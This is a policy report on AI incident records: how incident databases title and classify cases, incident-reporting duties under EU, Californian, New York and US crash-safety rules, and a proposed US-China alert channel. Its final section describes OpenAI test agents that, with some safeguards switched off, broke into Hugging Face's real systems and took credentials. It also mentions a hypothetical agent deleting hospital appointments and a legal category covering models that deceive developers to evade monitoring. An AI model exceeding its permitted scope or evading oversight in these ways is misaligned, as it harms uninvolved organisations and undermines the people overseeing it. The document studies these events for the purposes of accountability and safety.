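| Lawsuit filed | Use "allegedly", "reportedly" or a similar word | Tidyrow AI Agent Allegedly Deleted 11,400 Appointments at Northmere Hospital in England, Delaying Treatment |
| Company admits the event | State the admitted event directly, and stay cautious about contested causes or harm | Tidyrow AI Agent Deleted 11,400 Appointments at Northmere Hospital in England, Allegedly Delaying Treatment |
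| Settlement without admission | Continue to call the underlying wrongdoing alleged | No change |
| Court finding | State the finding directly, and name the court when useful | High Court Found Tidyrow Negligent After AI Agent Deleted Appointments and Delayed Treatment at Northmere Hospital in England |

After Tidyrow admits the deletion, "allegedly" moves to the other half of the title because only the delay is still disputed. The settlement adds nothing to the title because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to save money. If Tidyrow had settled without admitting the deletion, the first title would have stayed. The last title contains a judgement of fault, but the court made that judgement, and readers who doubt it know which ruling to look up. The incident date stays at 4 March throughout because editors use the date of the event whenever they can establish it.

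The rules work less well in practice than in the table. Atherton and McGregor also want stable titles that don't need replacing whenever a lawsuit develops, which gives an editor with a backlog a reason to leave the first version unchanged. Their list of title wordings also has no row for a company that wins in court. If the High Court had cleared Tidyrow, "allegedly delaying treatment" would still be true, since somebody did allege it, but leaving it in the title without the result would be unfair. Editors may mention a ruling in a note but do not have to.

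### Reversals, replies and notes

The guide's advice is firmer when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved at all, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged. Editors should then stop adding material or revise the entry to show the doubt. If they can no longer support AI involvement, they may have to reclassify the case or remove it from the incident collection. Removal is fair to the accused company, but it leaves people who saw the original entry with no explanation. Keeping a visible record marked as rejected, as the CVE programme does with software flaws, would correct the mistake for them too.

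The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* invites anyone listed in an entry to submit an account of what happened, why, and what they have done about it. Its example is Knightscope's reply after one of its security robots collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto in July 2016. Knightscope apologised, described the robot's sensors, and wrote that its machines had driven over 25,000 miles without any reported incident. The database counted this as a response but noted that Knightscope gave few details about preventing another collision.

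Version 2 uses "response" for replies and for any concrete action taken because of the incident, from a refund to a fine. A response attached to Tidyrow's entry could therefore be the company's defence or a penalty against it, and a reader would have to open the document to find out which.

Few companies reply. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, who founded the database, writes that companies are reluctant to share incidents largely because they fear lawsuits. He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it would not balance a public record that relies on outsiders' accounts. McGregor also calls for "blameless" reporting, which is harder to achieve in a database that names companies than in NASA's de-identified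 reports.

Editors can explain their decisions in a note, though Atherton and McGregor want them to do so sparingly. Suitable subjects include a date that was hard to establish, a dispute over whether AI was involved, and the choice to name a victim. In one template, the editor attributes the claim of AI involvement to a particular source and states that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. For a contested event, such a note is more useful than another "reportedly" in the title because it identifies the fact in doubt.

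### Facts that stay unknown

Even a carefully worded entry would leave some doubts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the database when it had over 750 incidents, looking for cases that were hard to handle with the editors' method. They also examined two classification schemes that researchers had applied to some of the incidents.

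Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm's faulty components entered the process, and the harm has no clear end because many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably count one incident or thousands. Other cases are difficult because the same product harms many people in nearly the same way, or because the harm is spread so thinly across society that no victim stands out.

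Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty about the facts unavoidable, and they distinguish unavailable information from unattainable information. If Tidyrow has the agent's log but won't publish it, the log is unavailable to an editor. If the log was never detailed enough, or somebody destroyed it, the missing information is unattainable because nobody can get it. Even developers don't always have the information they need, since customers may have changed the system or connected it to other software.

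They conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI incident documentation practice* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, puts more weight on the first-hand, validated reports that a mandate could add. These positions are compatible, because a legal duty to report can make a company disclose a log it is hiding but can't supply a log that was never kept.

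Paeth and colleagues also say that causation may be impossible to establish, because it concerns what would have happened without the AI. This seems too pessimistic for some software, which can be rerun in a way that an aircraft crash can't. An investigator with the hospital's backup could run the clean-up a hundred times without the delete permission and count how often records vanish. The reruns would need the same version of the agent and would yield only a probability, but the but-for test requires no more than that. The pessimism is justified for editors who work from news articles, because they can't do these reruns.

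They prefer to record the uncertainty. In one of the two schemes, which classifies technical causes, annotators mark each item as known or potential, save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade the item. Annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, and by the paper's own account, the database's core method did not explicitly handle this kind of uncertainty. Labels on individual claims would be more informative than a single "allegedly", which can leave readers unsure whether to doubt that the records vanished or that the agent deleted them.

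The paper is limited because several of its contributors edit the database and they deliberately chose difficult cases. It shows convincingly that such uncertainty exists, but not how many of the 750 entries it affects.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gets its news from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model sorts AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. It then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so if two of three articles are labeled hazards,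 the event is too.

The finding that harm occurred depends partly on what most newspapers reported. This works if most reporters are right, but several outlets may have repeated the same mistaken agency story. A separate model writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their countries.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The summary is written when the event enters the monitor. If Tidyrow took a week to examine its logs and then denied the hospital's account, the denial would probably not reach the original entry. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would add the denial to the existing incident.

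An OECD entry dated 1 December 2026 shows how readers can be misled when software groups separate events. Its title refers to AI-driven attacks that breached "government and simulated networks" in the UK and Canada. The summary states that OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK, then describes real disruption to government services in Canada. It does not attribute the Canadian attacks to OpenAI, but a hurried reader could easily do so because OpenAI is the only company named. A human editor applying Atherton and McGregor's rules would have kept the two events apart and might have excluded the British one because it happened in a test.

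The OECD labels its AI-generated incident summaries as such. It warns that it does not independently verify third-party information, that entries may contain errors, and that the views expressed belong solely to the news outlets. The last disclaimer fits the linked articles better than the summaries, because no news outlet wrote the summaries. The published method has no procedure for a named company to correct or respond to an entry, although the OECD was developing a way to submit incidents under its common reporting framework.

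Automation allows much wider coverage. The OECD listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards in late 2026. The accuracy of automated classification is harder to judge. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a test of the system used until November 2024, in which 89 per cent of the items flagged as incidents were correct and the system found 90 per cent of the real ones. It scored only 57 per cent at identifying the type of harm. The description of the newer method gives no comparable figures.

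The AI Incident Database also uses language models. Its *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a tool that scores the severity of each kind of harm and gives a confidence rating. But Atherton and McGregor require editors who use AI tools to open the source and check every quotation and date. This requirement may be the main practical difference between the two projects.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database, in that it relies mainly on news and trade media, and people review what the public submits. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, and the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as a private project on reputational risk that became a public resource. According to a description reposted by beSpacific, it has over 1,000 entries, with fields such as country, sector and operator. The label "operator" gives readers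 less warning than "alleged deployer" that the company may dispute its role.

AIAAIC also has a declared cause. Influence (2021), a public relations publication, describes it as nonpartisan but also reports that it "makes the case for" openness about AI and algorithms. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in cases where secrecy seems to have contributed to a controversy. An advocate can still keep accurate records, and readers can allow for a stated aim more easily than a hidden one. But because AIAAIC seeks out cases involving secrecy, its entries are not a reliable measure of how secretive AI companies are.

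### What happens after the harm

Critics of the AI Incident Database argue that press reports contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism in *From Incidents to Insights*, but think the reports are valuable as a rich record of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after something goes wrong. If so, the database would be most useful to people who study responsibility, even though the project declines to assign it.

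The researchers downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response. Of those reports, 163 had the tag. Only five of the 163 were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer, which is what the tag originally meant. The rest recorded remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or the reactions of victims, parents and politicians. None of the five had enough technical detail to help another company avoid the same failure.

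The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in 33 per cent of those with a response. Neither was known in 9.4 per cent of all incidents, compared with 29 per cent of those with a response. Richards and colleagues infer that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely.

The figures do not support that inference well. Where nobody knows who made or used the system, the tagged responses must come from other people, so the comparison mixes companies' replies with public outrage. The gap between 45 and 33 per cent also amounts to only about six incidents out of 48. The data do support the narrower but still useful conclusion that companies that everybody can identify rarely answer in detail.

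The individual cases are stronger evidence. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated what were reportedly AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Police had recovered no images, and neither the tool's developer nor the person who used it was publicly known. The reports attached to the incident still describe parents organising, the school promising to educate students, a 14-year-old victim starting a charity, and members of Congress reintroducing a bill. A legislator or a sociologist would want these details, though a safety investigator would probably have left most of them out.

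Richards and her co-authors also suggest that organisations get better responses than ordinary users do. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, the company published a blog post. When another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. The authors call this evidence tentative, and two cases that differ in so many ways can't establish a pattern.

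### Can a record built from press reports be neutral?

The wording of an entry can be reasonably neutral. Atherton and McGregor's title rules treat an accusation the same way regardless of who makes it, and forbid speculation about motives. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) applies a similar standard to outside classification schemes, whose categories should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties".

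That standard is hard to meet. The guide sorts events into "misuse", "failure" and "security", and the first two labels already suggest where blame lies. "Misuse" points to the person who used the system, and "failure" to the system or its developer. Filing the hospital case under "failure" would favour the contractor. Naming the system, the developer or the deployer in a title also directs readers to that party, much as the choice of verb does.

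Selection is a bigger obstacle, because no editing rule can fix it. By the guide's own account, rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language sources are likely to be over-represented. Individual contributors' interests also affect which events are recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told them about stopping the search for articles on an incident when further articles added nothing new or time ran out.

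Incident counts do not measure culpability. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. To compare Tesla's safety with another carmaker's, a reader would need to know how far each company's cars had driven with the software switched on and how likely the press was to report each crash. A company's total can also rise because it sells many products, or change suddenly because an editor merged two versions of its name. The same caution applies to trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A growing share for cyberattacks could mean that cyberattacks became more common or that journalists reported less on other themes.

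A database built from press reports can therefore treat the parties in each entry fairly without being neutral about which events it includes. Famous companies have reason to complain that reporters watch them more closely than their competitors, but people harmed by obscure companies have a more serious complaint, because their cases may be missing altogether. If Northmere and Tidyrow had settled privately before any journalist heard about the lost appointments, probably none of these databases would include the event.

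## Reporting AI incidents to governments and neutral bodies

Northmere and Tidyrow could settle privately and keep the lost appointments out of the press, but a private agreement can't cancel a legal duty to report. Such duties are still rare for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content rather than harm. California and New York have since passed reporting laws.

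### Five duties to report

Two of the reporting duties compared below come from the EU's AI Act. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 to developers of the largest general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. The oldest duty comes from a 2021 order by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and covers crashes involving automated driving.

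| Question | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Makers and operators of the vehicles |
| What facts? | The incident and its likely link to the system | Relevant information on the incident and possible remedies | Date, short description, why it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally | Much as in California | Time, place, vehicle, injuries and a narrative |
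| How soon? | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones |
| Who sees the report? | A national regulator, then the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office and sometimes national regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | NHTSA, and the public except for parts the company claims as confidential |
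| Can the receiver punish? | Yes | Yes, the Commission can fine | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | The attorney general can seek penalties | Yes |
| Does a report count as an admission? | No express rule, but the trigger is a causal link | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule, but the trigger does not depend on cause |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) notes that reporting deadlines vary with the severity and type of incident. A company generally has at most 15 days after learning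 of an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

A provider must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is AI law's nearest equivalent to sealing off a crash site. It can conflict with safety, because the provider may need to change a faulty system at once to stop it from hurting anyone else. The provider could usually meet both needs by saving an exact copy of the system before repairing it.

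Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026 a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and moved those requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, and the law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that dates the amendments do not address stay the same.

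But the postponed sections, listed in *Article 113*, contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so nobody has anything to report under Article 73 yet. The argument looks strong, though a regulator might reject it.

Article 55 has no such gap and has applied since August 2025 to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. For now, this is the EU duty more likely to produce reports, although its deadline of "without undue delay" gives developers much more room to argue than a 15-day limit.

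SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "critical safety incidents" of four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

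Only the last category requires no harm, so it is closest to a near miss in aviation. An agent that broke into another company's network without injuring anyone would probably fall outside the two categories that require an injury. New York's law, which largely follows California's definitions, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws would clearly require a report on the hospital's lost appointments. Northmere is in England, outside the EU and the United States, and even in the EU, an agent that removes duplicate bookings probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The loss was reversible because the hospital had a backup, and it fell far short of the catastrophe thresholds in California and New York. If the delay had seriously harmed a patient in France, Article 55 might have required a report, provided the agent ran on one of the largest models. Only the developer would have had to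 make that report, and it might not have known about the patient.

### A crash report that left out the dragging

The NHTSA order relies much less on a company's judgement about causes. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system contributed. Under the version in force since June 2025, the company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Earlier versions required a report within one day and an update after ten days.

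A company can comply with a neutral trigger and still write a misleading report. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

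The initial reports left out the dragging, which the robotaxi did, so a reader could reasonably have blamed only the human driver who started the accident. The case supports giving the body that receives reports some power to punish, at least for false or incomplete ones. NASA can do without that power because it doesn't use pilots' reports to decide whether a fleet may stay on the road.

The public sees only part of what NHTSA receives. Companies can claim that a crash report's narrative contains confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so, leaving outsiders with a time, a place and a list of injuries. Companies can use the narratives to argue their side, so withholding them makes the published data more neutral but less useful for preventing crashes.

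### How a causal trigger pushes towards admission

Article 73 requires a company to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. A company that files a report is therefore telling a regulator that its product probably helped cause someone's injury. The experiments on the word "cause" suggest that a journalist who obtains the report may read blame into it.

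A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. ICAO's assurance that a cause doesn't imply fault is therefore little help to a company, which can owe compensation without being at fault and may already have conceded part of the claim in its incident report.

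The category for fundamental rights is even more awkward, because a company reporting under it has to say that its system led to a breach of legal obligations. If a recruitment tool rejected women unfairly, the report would come close to a confession of discrimination. According to an unofficial copy of *Article 73*, this is the only category the article covers for medical devices, which have their own reporting rules. A maker of medical software could thus report a patient's death under those older rules without conceding a breach of law, but reporting discrimination under the AI Act would come close to conceding one.

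These rules also give a company a reason not to investigate whether its system caused harm. The 15-day limit starts when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event counts as one only if the system led to the harm. A company that never looks into the link can claim that it was never aware of a serious incident. The duty to act on a "reasonable likelihood" of a link limits this tactic, since a regulator can ask what the company knew and when, but proving what the company should have suspected is slow.

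The European Commission lists accountability as one aim of the reporting duty, alongside detecting risks early and building public trust. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 to help companies prepare, but a template cannot resolve a conflict between the duty's aims.

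American law offers two partial remedies. The Food and Drug Administration also makes reporting depend on cause, requiring manufacturers to report when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. But under its rules, a report is not necessarily an admission, and the manufacturer may deny that its device caused the harm. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents goes further by keeping the required reports out of evidence in court. The cyber law is the better model because victims can still use other evidence.

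The other remedy is a factual trigger like NHTSA's. It would need adapting, because software often runs in the background of events it has nothing to do with. If a patient dies while an AI tool is taking notes in the same ward, a report would serve no purpose. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an AI agent sent commands to a system in the hour before that system lost data or stopped working. Tidyrow could report under such a rule without conceding anything about the cause, which an investigator could then determine.

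### One form, many reporters

Even a fair rule for when to report an incident helps little if every authority collects different facts. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It is a form with 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, covering the event, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. It covers only what facts to report, so governments that adopt it can still set their own deadlines, recipients and penalties.

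McGregor writes that the framework led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO, and the Commission wants its own template to align with the framework. The framework uses an idea from aviation, that countries can pool their records if they describe events in the same way. This suits aircraft accidents better because they are much more alike than AI incidents. McGregor's examples of AI incidents include a camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and criminals who used deepfaked faces to pass a bank's identity checks. A single form can record the date and harm of both, but an engineer would learn little from seeing them grouped together.

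The OECD's definition of an incident, like the AI Act's, includes events that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Countries that copy the form without changing the definition will also have the problem of deciding whether an AI system led to an event.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed an AI incident reporting system for the United States. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* summarises the March 2024 report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, which proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to send in what they knew. The framework would be "federated", with different sectors collecting data to a shared standard.

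Dixon and Frase looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and concluded that each kind of reporting has limits when used alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They found that only China, of the five jurisdictions they studied, had rules on reporting by citizens. In the hospital case, a citizen channel would let a patient report a missed appointment, the engineer could report the skipped rehearsal, and the developer could send the agent's version number, but none of them could supply the other two facts.

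Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries on seven dimensions, including the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, and how far a risk must materialise before anyone reports it. They conclude that pursuing both learning and accountability could require separate systems. One could be a voluntary exchange like those in aviation, and another could take complaints from citizens that could lead to audits.

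Their case for several channels rests partly on data about bird strikes. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91 per cent reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff sent 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had also filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

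Bird strikes are an easy case, however, because the aircraft lands with a dent or a carcass that several people whose jobs include reporting can see. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects may not know that an algorithm was involved. Extra reporting channels can also make confidentiality harder to protect, because staff need names, times and places to recognise that two reports concern the same event. One office would have to hold all the names until staff had matched the reports and could remove the identities.

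Wei and Heim's comparison with agricultural pesticides may fit AI better than the airline comparison. Pesticides pass through many hands and can harm people far from the farm, much as an AI system can pass from its developer to a hospital and harm patients there. Reports on pesticides come through farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments, among others, and a complete picture of AI incidents might need as many organisations.

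### Who could host a confidential hub

A confidential hub would let companies share incidents without revealing their names to the public or a regulator. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 proposal by Kris Shrishak for a voluntary system modelled on the FAA's. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed that year to share information on vulnerabilities and threats with one another. An industry group can set up quickly because its members already have some trust in one another, but outsiders cannot tell what information it leaves out.

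NASA worked as a host for incident reports because it understood aviation and could not punish pilots. The closest American candidate for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency that sets standards and does not license AI. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 proposed voluntary reporting there. But NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also controls exports of AI chips, so a foreign company might hesitate to send it an honest account of a failure. NIST also cannot protect companies from the lawsuits they fear.

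McGregor would start with security incidents. Governments already collect data on software flaws, and companies mostly find this useful. Collecting data that could increase the liability of powerful companies is politically much harder. He supports H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the various kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. This approach is politically realistic, but it delays reporting on some of the most common harms. For example, nobody attacked Northmere's booking system, so the deletion would not count as a security incident under most definitions.

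A hub could publish hazards quickly without deciding who was responsible, as NASA does in its alerts. It would be less able than NASA to hide its sources. Thousands of pilots fly the same model of aircraft, whereas a report that describes a new kind of failure in a leading AI model may point to only one company. The hub could wait until several companies had seen the same problem, but the delay would make the warning less useful.

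### An accident investigator without wreckage

CSET also recommends an independent agency that would investigate significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. In 2016, computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. Unlike a hub, an investigator can question several companies and compare their evidence. It can also separate causal findings from liability, as accident investigators do, which neither a regulator nor a company reporting on itself can do convincingly.

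Most of what air accident investigators rely on would have to be created for AI. Wreckage stays where it fell until someone moves it, and airliners must carry flight recorders. AI systems leave logs, but these may be spread across the developer, the deployer and a cloud provider, any of which may routinely delete its part. The developer may also retire the model. A body investigating AI incidents would therefore need the power to order companies to preserve evidence within hours of an incident, probably before it knew whether the incident was worth investigating. With that evidence, it could sometimes rerun the incident, which the NTSB cannot do with a crash.

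Aviation authorities know who the operators are because airliners are registered and airlines are licensed. The firms that build frontier models are few enough to list, so a duty to report incidents or preserve evidence could work for them much as it does for Boeing. But anyone with a credit card can deploy an agent, and most deployers have no safety department and have never dealt with a regulator. Investigators would usually hear about these deployers' incidents from a customer or a newspaper. By then, the only log might cover just the last seven days and miss the incident.

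A new agency would also have to be selective. Wei and Heim note that AI incident investigation and analysis are still immature, so the agency might do better to investigate a dozen serious cases thoroughly than to produce hundreds of short reports from company statements. Thorough investigations would at least establish what evidence to keep.

### Sharing incidents between rival governments

A company that reports to a regulator can usually expect a court to limit its punishment. A government that warns a rival about its own AI has no such protection, because the rival can respond with sanctions or a cyberattack. The government may still have good reasons to send a warning. For example, if its AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers across a border, the rival may mistake the accident for an attack.

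States have solved related problems before. In 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their navies and on regular meetings to discuss incidents. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, drawn up after Chernobyl, requires a state to tell others when radiation from an accident may reach them. The state must report the accident's time, place and nature, and its cause, whether "assumed or established", so a government can report a suspected cause before it has proved one.

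Researchers have proposed similar measures for AI. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the one for navies. Participants in a 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, discussed crisis hotlines and incident sharing. AI incidents can be harder to trace than nuclear accidents. Moscow could not conceal the Chernobyl accident because Swedish instruments picked up the radiation before any Soviet announcement, but an AI agent's traffic can pass through servers in several countries without showing who ran it.

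On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither quoted text defines an incident, which probably matters more than the different names.

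Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* offered different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

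Triolo's threshold is better for a warning, because access comes before most harm and the agent's owner can often confirm it from logs. But it would produce far more alerts than Chan's, perhaps so many that officials would stop reading them. Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents to it. Without one, a government might have no warning to pass on, and neither California's definition nor New York's clearly covers unauthorised access that injures nobody.

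An alert would also need to include attribution, which ceasefire monitors often leave out. Beijing could see for itself that unusual traffic had reached its hospitals. It would learn what to look for and where the traffic came from if the sender wrote, "An agent that an American company was testing reached these addresses at this time, and the company has stopped it." The sender would not need to say who was at fault. It would also want to say that it had not ordered the intrusion, which the receiver could not easily check. This claim is more credible if the alert arrives before the receiver has found the agent, since a government running a secret attack has little reason to reveal it.

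Each alert would also give up some secrecy, because an account of how an agent got into a network describes both a weakness in the victim's defences and a capability of the sender's AI. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of high tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. One option is to limit the first alert to addresses, times and a contact who can answer questions, and leave the method of entry for technical staff to discuss later.

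On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

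Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Bessent described a different result to CNBC, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Both governments have, however, put the incident channel in writing, though neither had announced in those statements that it was working. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

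## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the dispute over responsibility

AI agents had already broken into real companies' computers when the United States and China announced their incident channel in September 2026. Most of the cases that became public that summer happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a developer wants the agent to attack only a simulated target, but the agents reached real systems over the internet. The companies mostly agree about which model did what, but they disagree about the causes, the number of incidents and who was responsible for preventing them.

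### How Hugging Face found out who had broken in

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, published the first public record, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It reported that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. The company said it did not know which model powered the agents, and it reported the case to law enforcement.

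Hugging Face was right to leave the model blank, because the log showed what kind of attacker this was but not who owned it. The company was less careful when it added that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy", which would lead most readers to imagine a criminal. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had switched off some of its own safeguards for a test.

OpenAI gave its account of the events in a technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in one of the company's tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.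 The attribution is strong because the two companies found matching evidence in separate records.

OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had named a combination of models, although the headline mentions only one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement does not address whether OpenAI had been careless.

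### What OpenAI and the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. On 26 August they published a joint 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

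| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff, and records of training and tests | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI, and conversations with nine of its researchers |
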